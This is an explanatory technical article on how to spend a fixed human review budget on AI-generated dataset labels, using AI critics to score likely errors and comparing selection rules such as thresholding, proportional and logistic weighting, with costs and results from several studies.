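# Dividing a fixed human labelling budget between AI labels and human review with the help of AI critics

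## The labelling problem and the three-step scheme

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph paired with the name of the object it shows, or a tweet marked as ironic or sincere. People have traditionally supplied these labels, which becomes slow and expensive once a dataset reaches tens of thousands of items. Large language models can now label an item for a fraction of a cent, but they get some items wrong, and a wrong label looks just like a right one. A team that can afford to have people check only some of the labels has to decide which ones.

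*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice can affect accuracy. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer the 940 yes-or-no training questions about radiology images in the VQA-RAD dataset. GPT-4o was right 69.85% of the time, which leaves about 283 wrong labels. If people have time to check 283 items, they could choose them at random. A random selection contained 85 of the errors, and correcting those would raise accuracy to 78.89%. They could also use a second call to GPT-4o to rate how likely each answer is to be wrong. The 283 items rated most likely to be wrong contained 160 errors, and correcting those would raise accuracy to 86.87%, with the other 123 errors left in the data.

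### The three steps

Lin and colleagues call their procedure Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT). N is the number of items, and B is the human budget, the number of items that people can review. The procedure has three steps.

1. An AI annotator gives every one of the N items a label.
2. An AI critic, which may be a different model or a second call to the same one, receives each item together with its label and returns an error score, ε̂ᵢ. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates εᵢ, the true chance that the label on item i is wrong.
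3. A selection rule turns the error scores into review probabilities. The review probability πᵢ is the chance that item i goes to a person, and the πᵢ may add up to no more than B. Where a person reviews an item, the human label replaces the machine's; everywhere else the machine's label stands.

The simplest selection rule is thresholding, which sets π to 1 for the B highest scores and to 0 for the rest. Other rules select more randomly. Under any rule, a wrong machine label that no person reviewed stays in the dataset and is called a missed error here.

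Neither model needs training for the task, only a prompt. The scheme does make one large assumption, that the human label is correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a production system for labelling e-commerce data under a controlled human-review budget, makes the same assumption but concedes that human labels can be inconsistent, especially where the labelling rules are subjective.

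Plain active learning, the older way to spend a labelling budget, starts without machine labels. People label a small starting set, and a student model (the model the dataset is meant to train) learns from it and makes predictions for the unlabelled pool. People then label the items that should improve the student most, the student trains again, and the cycle repeats. A common way to pick those items is uncertainty sampling, which selects the ones where the student's predictions are least certain. For a yes-or-no task, Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2024), in *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation*, describe this as choosing the item whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. A blurry photograph that the AI annotator happened to label correctly may be well worth a human label in active learning, but reviewing it under the three-step scheme wastes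 part of the budget because the label is already correct.

### What the finished dataset is for

Sometimes the labels themselves are the product. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) built a benchmark of 13,595 fields from French medical directories of 1887 to 1906, and wrong labels in a benchmark distort the score of every system tested on it. Here a review helps only when it replaces a wrong label. On average, the number of errors removed by reviewing a set of items equals the sum of their εᵢ. The best set is therefore the B items whose labels are most likely to be wrong, and thresholding is the natural rule if the critic ranks the items well.

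Often, though, the labels are used to train a student model, and a wrong label then matters only through its effect on the student. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier human–AI labelling systems for considering only label accuracy, since more accurate labels do not always produce a better model. A student can also perform well despite some wrong labels. On CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, about 2,800 errors remained after review, but the student still scored 87.95% on test images, against 88.66% for a student trained only on human labels. The number of errors removed is therefore an imperfect guide to which reviews help the student. How training treats AI and human labels also affects the student's performance.

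Social scientists often want a rate, an average or a regression coefficient rather than the label of each item. In one test case, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) estimates differences in hate speech between platforms using a corpus of 2,974 online comments, with a main budget of 300 human-labelled ones. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in such estimates, but errors that lean to one side bias them.

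Thresholding can make such a bias worse. Suppose an AI annotator marks 1,000 of 10,000 comments as hateful, but 300 of those are harmless, and it misses 400 hateful comments among the other 9,000. The true rate is 11%, and the annotator's estimate is 10%. Suppose the critic then gives its highest scores to comments marked hateful, and people review 500 of those and correct all 300 false alarms. The share of correct labels rises from 93% to 96%, but the estimated rate falls to 7%, four times as far from the true rate as before. The fix is to give every item some chance of review, including those that look safe, so that the reviewed sample reveals errors of both kinds.

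### The ideal budget

Lin and colleagues call B "ideal" when it equals the number of machine errors, which is N times the annotator's error rate. GPT-4o labelled 88.48% of CIFAR10 correctly, so the ideal budget there is 11.52% of the dataset, or 5,760 images. This is the smallest budget that could repair every error, and it does so only if every review goes to a wrong label. That requires a critic that scores every wrong label above every right one.

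With an imperfect critic at the ideal budget, each review of a correct label leaves one error unreviewed, so the number of wasted reviews equals the number of missed errors. Lin and colleagues published the number of wasted reviews on six datasets when GPT-4o critiqued its own labels. The other figures in this table follow by arithmetic. The last column shows the share of errors that reviewing the same number of randomly selected labels would catch on average.

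| Dataset | Items | Ideal budget | Wasted reviews (= missed errors) | Share of errors caught | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology questions) | 940 | 283 | 123 | 57% | 30% |
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 50,000 | 5,760 | 2,805 | 51% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 13,086 | 6,395 | 51% | 22% |
| Emotion (tweets) | 3,257 | 586 | 302 | 48% | 18% |
| Irony (tweets) | 2,862 | 967 | 591 | 39% | 34% |
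| Stanford Cars (car models) | 8,143 | 778 | 594 | 24% | 10% |

About half is typical, which is far from ideal. On the irony task, the critic did barely better than chance. The annotator was most accurate on Stanford Cars, with over 90% of labels right, but the critic found the smallest share of the remaining errors there, so a good annotator does not guarantee that the errors it leaves will be easy to find.

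In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, label quality rose quickly as the review budget grew, then flattened out. On most of the datasets, some errors remained until people had reviewed everything. They advise measuring the annotator's accuracy and then adding a buffer to the ideal budget. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap between the student and its fully human-trained counterpart on four of the six datasets, and narrowed it on the other two.

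Measuring that accuracy also uses human labels, because it requires a random audit, in which people review items drawn at random regardless of their error score. A small audit gives an imprecise estimate. If the true error rate is 11.52%, an audit of 200 items has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.4 percentage points. For 50,000 images, the estimated ideal budget could then range from roughly 3,500 to 8,000 reviews.

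### What it costs

Lin and colleagues compare the cost of labelling 50,000 images by hand with the cost of using AI labels and reviewing some of them. At $0.08 a label, people could label every image for $4,000. GPT-4o uses about 200 tokens per image (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill) at $10 per million, so the annotator costs $100 and the critic another $100. Human review of 5,000 images adds $400, bringing the total to $600. If the critic is instead Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, running on eight rented processors for six days, the total is about $2,500, including $2,000 for the critic.

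The 5,000 reviews fall a little short of the ideal budget for CIFAR10, but the missing 760 would cost only about $60. The price per label is less certain. Lin and colleagues attribute it to an average from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, an older worked example, gives a cost of $0.08 for a label produced by an algorithm alone and $0.26 for an image labelled by people. Eight cents may therefore be closer to a platform fee than to the full price of human work, although the people in that example were drawing boxes around birds, which is slower than choosing one of ten classes. At $0.26 per label, the two bills rise to $13,000 and $1,500, but the saving changes only from 85% to 88%.

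Collecting several opinions on each item also raises the cost. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* recommends more than one labeller per item, and AWS charges for each. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, three people review each of 200,000 pages, which costs $5,000 in platform fees and $7,200 in reviewers' pay.

The comparison leaves out the cost of writing and testing the prompts, collecting human labels for the accuracy check, drawing up guidelines and training the reviewers. Much of this work costs about the same for a thousand items as for fifty thousand, so it adds the most per item on small datasets. At eight cents a label, people could answer all 940 VQA-RAD questions for $75, which leaves almost nothing to save. Radiologists charge more than that, and avoiding a label saves the most money when experts do the labelling. But GPT-4o was wrong on three in ten of those questions,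 so the experts would still have many labels to correct.

The comparison also counts a review as one average label, but the critic is meant to send people the doubtful cases, which probably take longer. Reviewers may save some of that time if they can see the model's answer. In a small trial in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label texts when they couldn't see the model's labels. But Yi cites work by Schroeder and colleagues (2025) in which showing people the model's labels did not speed them up and made them more likely to choose the model's answer. Counting a review as one ordinary label is a reasonable starting point, but a short timed pilot would give a better estimate.

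### Where the scheme came from

The idea of sending the least certain machine labels to people predates ChatGPT. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), GPT-3 labelled every item, and the researchers measured its confidence by the score it assigned to the first word of its answer. They spent the whole human budget on relabelling items, starting with those where GPT-3 was least confident.

Not every commercial model exposes such scores. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, worked around this by asking ChatGPT about each item with seven differently worded prompts. They tried two measures of uncertainty, the model's stated confidence averaged over the prompts and the entropy of its answers. Entropy measures how much the answers disagree. It is zero when all seven match and, for a yes-or-no question, peaks at about 0.68 when they split four to three. The items with the lowest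 uncertainty kept ChatGPT's labels, and people labelled the rest.

Stated confidence proved unreliable. On a news-topic dataset, 94.3% of items received a confidence between 0.8 and 1, which hardly separates good labels from bad, and on a paraphrase dataset the more confident answers agreed less often with the human labels. Entropy worked better, and Li and colleagues report that using it to split the work raised a student model's score by up to 21% over a random split. The largest gain came on a task about shifts in word meaning, with ChatGPT labelling 60% of the data, where the student scored 55.9 with entropy and 46.2 with the random split. But the random split scored 50.3 when ChatGPT labelled 80%, which is hard to explain unless the scores are noisy, so part of the 21% is probably luck. The benefit also depended on the task. For news topics, the split cut costs by a third with no loss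 compared with human labelling, but for detecting stance in tweets or predicting which conversations would turn hostile, giving ChatGPT any of the work made the student worse.

In CoAnnotating, the only evidence about a label comes from the model that produced it. Later systems added a separate verifier. In a design by Wang and colleagues, described in *It's Not Just Labeling* (2025), a language model produces labels with explanations, a verifier assesses them, and people relabel the ones that look wrong. Some verifiers of this kind were small classifiers that needed their own human-labelled training data. ACT replaced them with a prompted general-purpose model and extended the method from text to images.

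Yi calls review guided by confidence scores the dominant way to combine human and machine labelling, and proposes instead that two models from different developers label each item and people see only the items on which the models disagree. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fix the error rate that the user will tolerate, then look for the cheapest division of the work between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. Their calculation determines the human workload, whereas the three-step scheme fixes the human budget B from the start.

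## How an AI critic scores the chance that a label is wrong

A review list can be no better than the error scores used to build it. Lin and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with five photographs that an AI annotator has labelled as cats or non-cats. The critic gives their labels error scores of 0.001, 0.950, 0.010, 0.999 and 0.000. A person reviews the second and fourth labels, and both are wrong. Real scores separate wrong labels from right ones much less cleanly, partly because of how the critic produces them.

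### Prompts and scores

Lin and colleagues tested the following methods. The first four work with any chat model, but the last two need one whose internal probabilities the user can read, which in practice usually means an open-weight model.

| Method | What goes in | What the critic writes | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Item and label | A number | That number |
| Stated probability after reasoning | Item and label | Reasoning, then a number | That number |
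| Five-level rating | Item and label | Reasoning, then a level from 1 to 5 | The level, used as a rank |
| Critique of the annotator's reasoning | Item and the annotator's reasoning | Reasoning, then a number | That number |
| Yes/no probability | Item and label | "Yes" or "No", with or without reasoning first | The probability of "yes" against "no" |
| Perplexity | Item and label | Reasoning, then "Yes" or "No" | A rank based on the verdict and the perplexity of the reasoning |

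The simplest prompt contains the image, a numbered list of the possible classes and the number of the class the annotator chose. The critic must reply with only the probability that the label is wrong, to three decimals. The second prompt is the same, except that the critic must write out its reasoning before the probability. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so the reasoning can affect the probability only if it comes first.

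The rating prompt offers five levels: correct, correct but not sure, not sure, incorrect but not sure, and incorrect. Its drawback is that many labels can get the same rating. For example, if the budget is 300 reviews and the critic rates 200 labels "incorrect" and 400 "incorrect but not sure", people review all 200 of the first group and a random 100 of the second, because the ratings don't rank labels within a level. The levels also aren't probabilities, so a rule that needs probabilities can't use them directly.

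In the fourth method, which Lin and colleagues call "devil's advocate", the critic reads the annotator's step-by-step reasoning instead of just the label. This can reveal a mistake that the label alone would not, such as a description of antlers followed by the answer "horse". But a fluent argument for a wrong label might lead the critic to accept it.

### Scores from a model's internals

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The yes/no method asks whether the label is wrong and reads off two of those probabilities:

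ε̂ = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.50, with the rest spread over other words, the error score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375. This turns a one-word verdict into a finely graded score, which produces far fewer ties than a five-level rating.

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model was, on average, about each token of its own text. For a text of T tokens,

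PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means that it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The method treats low perplexity as a sign of a firm verdict. People first review the labels with a "yes" verdict and low perplexity, then "yes" with high perplexity, then "no" with high perplexity, and finally "no" with low perplexity. The result is an order of review and nothing more, so it works only with thresholding.

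### The annotator's confidence and trained classifiers

The cheapest error score is the annotator's own uncertainty about its answer, because it needs no separate critic. CoAnnotating measured this uncertainty using the annotator's stated confidence and the disagreement among its answers. A critic instead receives the label as a claim to check, can use its whole response to check it, and may be a different model. The two signals could complement each other, and Lin and colleagues suggest combining them but did not test this.

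Another option is to train a small classifier to predict errors. People mark a sample of the annotator's labels as right or wrong, and the classifier learns which features go with mistakes. It can also learn how often the annotator errs on the task, which a prompted critic can only guess. But each new task needs a new classifier, and its training labels use up part of the human budget. Lin and colleagues compared ACT with confidence-driven inference, an earlier method that uses such a classifier, at the same total budget. On all six datasets, ACT brought the student's performance closer to that of a student trained only on human labels. Its advantage was about three percentage points on CIFAR10 but only 0.05 on irony.

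### Two measures of a critic

Lin and colleagues judge a critic by how much the labels improve when people follow its scores. Their first measure, annotation quality gain (AQG), applies to a fixed budget B:

AQG(B) = (Q after review − Q before review) / (Q maximum − Q before review)

Q can be any measure of label quality. If Q is accuracy, AQG is the share of the annotator's errors that the review repairs. The shares of errors caught that are listed in the table of ideal budgets, such as 57% for the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, are therefore AQG values.

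The second measure, area under budget sensitivity (ABS), averages AQG over every budget from no reviews to a review of the whole dataset. With b as the share of items that people review,

ABS = ∫₀¹ AQG(bN) db ≈ (1/N) × Σ AQG(B), summed over B from 0 to N

Random review has an ABS of 50%, because reviewing a random 20% of the items repairs about 20% of the errors, and the two shares match in the same way at every other budget. Even a perfect critic scores below 100%, because humans still have to review each wrong label to repair it. If the annotator's error rate is e, a perfect critic's ABS is 1 − e/2, which is 85% on VQA-RAD and 95% on Stanford Cars. A score of 60% is therefore only 10 points above random review.

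ABS also has a simple link to a more familiar quantity. Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, which statisticians call the area under the ROC curve. Under thresholding,

ABS = e/2 + (1 − e) × A

On Stanford Cars, where GPT-4o was the annotator, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest ABS as critic, at 70.9%, compared with 60.6% for GPT-4o itself and 53.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The formula converts these to A values of about 0.73, 0.62 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. ABS values from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because under this formula ABS changes with the annotator's error rate even when the critic's ability to tell wrong labels from right ones stays the same.

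ABS is useful for comparing critics before the review budget is set. Once a team knows that it can review 10% of its items, AQG at that budget is more useful. ABS gives budgets of 80% or 90% the same weight as 10%, so a critic can raise its score by sorting labels that the team won't review.

### What the ACT experiments found

The experiments covered the six datasets in the earlier table and six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters each (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5). Lin and colleagues tried two annotator prompts, one with written reasoning and one without, and seven critic prompts. They used GPT-4o with written reasoning as the annotator in the main critic tests. Most results come from a single run, but the models ranked in the same order in five repeat runs on smaller samples.

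Writing out their reasoning helped critics more than annotators. It made GPT-4o a better annotator on every dataset but did not consistently help the other models. For critics, it raised ABS by as much as 22.46% compared with stating only a probability, and it was the best prompting method on four of the six datasets. Lin and colleagues suggest that recognising an object is mostly pattern matching, while finding a mistake requires explicit reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

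Methods that use internal probabilities often improved the scores of a given open-weight model, most consistently those of InternVL2.5. But they beat the best prompting result on only two datasets, mainly because the strongest models in the study did not expose those probabilities. The yes/no method is still worth trying for a team that already runs an open-weight critic, since it requires only a one-word answer.

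A model can critique its own labels (self-criticism) or another model's (cross-criticism). Cross-criticism usually gave the best ABS, but self-criticism was close behind on most datasets. On VQA-RAD, for example, GPT-4o found 160 of the 283 errors in its own answers. Four of the five other models found between 149 and 159, and Qwen2.5-VL found the most with 170, which still left 113 errors (40%) in the data.

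The next table shows the same comparison for all six datasets, each at its ideal budget. The figures are calculated from Lin and colleagues' published counts of wasted reviews.

| Dataset | Errors | Found by GPT-4o checking itself | Found by the best other model | Share that the best other model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 283 | 160 | 170 | 40% |
| CIFAR10 | 5,760 | 2,955 | 3,068 | 47% |
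| Fashion-MNIST | 13,086 | 6,691 | 6,999 | 47% |
| Emotion | 586 | 284 | 287 | 51% |
| Irony | 967 | 376 | 512 | 47% |
| Stanford Cars | 778 | 184 | 264 | 66% |

On four datasets, the best other model found at most four percentage points more of the errors than GPT-4o did when criticising its own labels. The gain was larger on irony (14 points) and Stanford Cars (10 points), where self-criticism was weakest. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of using a different model as the critic, because Lin and colleagues could pick the best of five critics after seeing the results. They cite evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs as a possible reason for the benefit. A different model can still repeat the annotator's mistake, and its agreement then makes a wrong label look safe.

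Models that were good annotators also tended to be good critics. This makes sense if a critic finds errors mainly by working out the correct label itself. Lin and colleagues therefore advise testing the candidate models as annotators on a small human-labelled set, then using the most accurate as annotator and the runner-up as critic.

This shortcut is appealing because testing critics directly takes many more labels. An annotator with 88% accuracy makes about 24 errors in a test set of 200 items. If a critic finds half of them, the 95% margin of error on its detection rate is about ±20 points. The margin on the annotator's accuracy is only about ±4.5 points, because it is measured on all 200 items. A test of that size still can't reliably identify the runner-up when two models are only a couple of points apart.

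### Ranking and calibration

An error score can be useful for its ranking or its calibration. A critic ranks well if wrong labels tend to get higher scores than correct ones. It is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 30% of the labels with a score of 0.3 are wrong. Thresholding depends only on the ranking, because if a critic halved all its scores, the same B labels would still have the highest ones.

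Rules that use the scores as probabilities need more than the right order. The proportional rule reviews items at random, with chances proportional to their error scores. Halving every score wouldn't change those chances, but changing the ratios between scores would. Suppose a critic puts 1,000 labels in exactly the right order but greatly overestimates the chance that each is wrong, giving even the safest ones a score of 0.85. This table shows how each rule would allocate 100 reviews on average.

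| Labels | True chance of error | Critic's score | Reviews under thresholding | Reviews under the proportional rule, true chances | Reviews under the proportional rule, critic's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 0.95 | 100 | 46 | 11 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.90 | 0 | 34 | 21 |
| 700 | 5% | 0.85 | 0 | 20 | 68 |
| **Errors found** | | | **80** | **48** | **18** |

The labels contain 175 errors on average, so 100 random reviews would find 17 or 18. With this critic, the proportional rule does no better, even though the ranking is perfect. Thresholding finds 80. The scores would also mislead anyone who used them to set the budget, because they add up to 870, whereas calibrated scores would add up to the expected number of errors, 175.

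A random audit can correct the critic's scores. People check a random sample of labels from each band of scores, then replace the critic's scores in that band with the error rate they find. Temperature scaling uses labelled examples to fit a single adjustment that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Both methods use human labels, and neither helps if the critic gives right and wrong labels the same scores.

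Recent models still need this kind of correction. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and give a probability, from 1 to 100, that each answer was correct. The questions came from two benchmarks, the text-only MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, so the numbers were useful for ranking answers, but they were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. All eight models tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had a comparatively small gap, with average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy, while the largest gap was 59.6 points.

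These figures describe how confident models are in their own answers, whereas a critic scores the chance that someone else's answer is wrong. But the tasks are similar enough that a team should check the critic's scores against human labels before using them as probabilities.

### Error detection with 2026 models

The ACT models date from 2024 and early 2025. Choi and colleagues provide figures for newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On each benchmark, eight models judged one another's answers but not their own, producing more than 469,000 verdicts in total. The judging model saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, and returned a verdict of correct or incorrect and a probability. The main analysis uses only the verdicts.

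On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of the wrong answers it judged, catching about 60%, and rejected 15.6% of the right ones. A recent, capable critic can therefore still miss two errors in five when the material is hard. Qwen2.5-VL's result on VQA-RAD was almost the same, as its review list contained 60% of the wrong labels and 17% of the right ones. This similarity doesn't show that critics have stopped improving, because MMMU-Pro has ten options per question and VQA-RAD has only two.

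A critic can have a high share of correct verdicts and still miss many errors. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a critic that accepted every answer would be right 80.5% of the time and find no errors. Claude Sonnet 5, as GPT-5.5's critic, was right 84% of the time. A critic could reach that figure by accepting 95% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. Choi and colleagues therefore subtract the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers, which gives zero for a critic that accepts everything. For GPT-5.5 on MMMU-Pro, the difference was 44 percentage points.

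GPT-5.5 did better as a critic of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, with 89% of its verdicts correct on MMLU-Pro. But using a strong critic to check a weak annotator is an odd way to label a dataset, because the critic has to read every item and could usually have supplied the labels itself for a similar price. If the strongest model is the annotator, the critic is either the same model or a weaker one, and the remaining errors are those the strongest model could not avoid.

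### When judging is itself hard

Unlike these tasks, some labelling tasks have no answer key, such as deciding which of two essays is better. For such subjective tasks, Lin and colleagues suggest that the critic return a quality score or a ranking instead of a chance of error. For a long summary, they suggest splitting the text into separate factual statements and scoring each one, so that people need to check only the doubtful ones.

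*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make such judgements. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals where a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

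The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though both are among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. Each model's result has a margin of about ±10 points, so the benchmark is weak evidence for ranking the models. Scoring one proposal at a time, which is closer to what a labelling critic does, was no easier, and Fable 5 reached 58%. A critic that performs at chance doesn't help choose which labels to review, because its list would contain no more errors than a random list of the same length.

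Baig and colleagues traced some of the failures to the prompt. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. This hurt accuracy most on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, and removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. More context can therefore make a critic less accurate, and the only way to find out is to test the prompt with and without it.

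Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but the other models did not improve consistently with more reasoning. A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had the means to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

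## Rules for choosing which labels people review

Lin and colleagues tested three selection rules, each with its own formula for the review probability πᵢ.

| Rule | Review probability | Name in the ACT paper |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | πᵢ = 1 if ε̂ᵢ ≥ τ, otherwise 0 | Thresholding |
| Proportional rule | πᵢ = B × ε̂ᵢ / Σε̂ | Normalization |
| Logistic weighting | πᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ε̂ᵢ − α))) | Exponential weighting |

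### Meeting the budget

Thresholding uses the B-th highest score as its cut-off, τ. If several labels share that score, reviewing them all could exceed the budget. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, fill the last places by drawing at random among the tied labels, as with tied five-level ratings. Taking them in file order would be riskier because it could favour one source or date. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares review orders for 26,710 AI judgements. In that comparison, while the budget covers only part of a tied group, the share of errors caught rises in a straight line, as under random review.

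The proportional rule has no extra setting, because its probabilities always add up to B. But a probability exceeds 1 when the label's score is larger than Σε̂/B. The remedy is to set that probability to 1, divide the rest of the budget among the other labels in proportion to their scores, and repeat until no probability is above 1. A label with a score of 0 has no chance of review.

In logistic weighting, α is the score at which a label has a 50% chance of review, and β controls how steeply the probability rises around that score. As β grows, the rule approaches thresholding with τ = α. Lin and colleagues tried β = 10 and β = 100 and set α equal to τ, which only roughly meets the budget. Adjusting α until the probabilities add up to B meets it more exactly, and this is easy because raising α lowers all the probabilities.

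### A ten-item example

Suppose ten labels have error scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and people can review three of them. If the scores are calibrated, their sum, 4.0, is the expected number of errors. The average number of errors a rule finds is the sum of each label's score times the probability that the rule selects it for review.

| Error score | Thresholding | Logistic weighting (β = 10, α ≈ 0.543) | Proportional rule | Random choice |
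|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 (two labels) | 0 | 0.08 each | 0.23 each | 0.30 each |
| 0.2 (three labels) | 0 | 0.03 each | 0.15 each | 0.30 each |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| **Expected errors found** | **2.30** | **2.15** | **1.71** | **1.20** |

Setting α to the third-highest score, 0.6, would have produced only 2.6 reviews on average instead of three.

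If each label gets its own independent draw, both random rules meet the budget only on average. Under the proportional rule, this example would need more than three reviews about one time in three. The variation shrinks relative to the budget as the budget grows, because the standard deviation of the number of reviews is at most √B, which is about 71 for a budget of 5,000 reviews.

A fixed-size draw removes the variation in the number of labels selected. One method, systematic sampling, shuffles the labels and lays their selection probabilities end to end on a line, here of length 3. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and takes the labels at that point, one unit further on and two units further on. This always selects exactly three labels, and each label keeps its intended probability.

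### Why thresholding finds the most errors

Under the proportional rule, the label scored 0.9 has a 68% chance of review and the label scored 0.4 has a 30% chance. Moving ten percentage points from the lower-scored label to the higher-scored one leaves the expected number of reviews unchanged but raises the expected number of errors found by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05. A shift like this increases the expected number of errors found whenever one label has some chance of review and another that is more likely to be wrong is not certain to be reviewed. No such shift is possible only when the B labels most likely to be wrong are all reviewed with probability 1, which is thresholding.

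The argument depends on four assumptions: the scores rank the labels correctly, every error does the same harm, every review uses the same amount of the budget, and the only goal is to find errors. The random rules find fewer errors, but they give low-scored labels a chance of review, which matters for estimating rates and catching mistakes that the critic cannot detect.

A score that ranks well overall may still be a poor choice for a small budget, because thresholding sends people only the top of the list. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for finding errors in AI answers to maths problems, the model's own yes/no probability that the answer was right and the score from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they could not establish a difference in overall ranking. But with a budget of 5% of the answers, the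 classifier found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Across three models and two problem sets, its advantage at that budget ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 points.

### When errors or reviews differ in cost

If some errors do more harm or some reviews take longer, the best order is by expected harm removed per unit of review cost:

value of reviewing label i = ε̂ᵢ × hᵢ / cᵢ

Here hᵢ is the harm from leaving the label wrong, and cᵢ is the time needed to review it. Reviewing a label with a 30% chance of a $100 error is worth $15 a minute if it takes two minutes. Reviewing a label with a 90% chance of a $10 error is worth $9 a minute if it takes one minute, so that label comes second despite its higher error score. Unlike plain thresholding, this ranking requires calibrated scores.

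Working down this list can waste time at the end of the budget. Suppose people have ten minutes. One review takes six minutes and removes $6.60 of expected harm, and two others each take five minutes and remove $5. The six-minute review has the best rate, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would remove $10. Finding the exact best set is called the knapsack problem. With thousands of short reviews, working down the list is nearly as good, because the loss can't exceed the value of the first review that doesn't fit.

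A review also removes harm only if the reviewer can correct the mistake. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers by multiplying the error score by the likely harm and by an estimate of how easily a reviewer could correct the answer from the evidence. They compared this ranking with ranking by error score alone on a benchmark they built of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of all wrong answers corrected under each ranking, calculated from their published figures for errors left in place.

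| Share of answers reviewed | Ranked by error score | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 28% |
| 40% | 30% | 44% |

At the 20% budget, nearly all the answers on both lists were wrong, but the value ranking selected about 102 errors that could be fixed using the evidence, compared with about 43 for the error score. However, the value ranking sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because these were hard to repair, and it left more harm in place than the error score did when Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity. They assigned ease of correction by type of error, without measuring it on human reviewers, and assumed that every review cost the same. Ease of correction probably varies less in ordinary classification, where a reviewer who disagrees just picks another class, though it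 would still matter for a photograph too blurry for anyone to identify.

### Weighting labels by money

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) uses money as the weight in a real counting task, estimating how much US foundations and charities gave universities for research between 2020 and 2024. These funders describe each grant in a few words on their tax returns. The data held 121,070 distinct descriptions, covering 799,675 grant records worth $126.4 billion. A rule-based classifier and three language models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini) labelled every description, and their totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Three people independently labelled a sample of 651 descriptions, then together settled the 152 where they had disagreed about whether the grant was for research.

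The grant money is spread very unevenly across descriptions. One description, the single word "Education", covers grants worth $13.9 billion, while the average description covers about $1 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of mislabelling "Education" therefore puts more money at risk than an average description that is sure to be mislabelled.

Koomullil selects descriptions at random, with

π proportional to m × √(p(1 − p))

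where m is the amount of money that the description stands for and p is the predicted probability that it means research. The square root is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. Probabilities stop at 1, and the draw has a fixed size. The rule is random because the goal is an accurate total.

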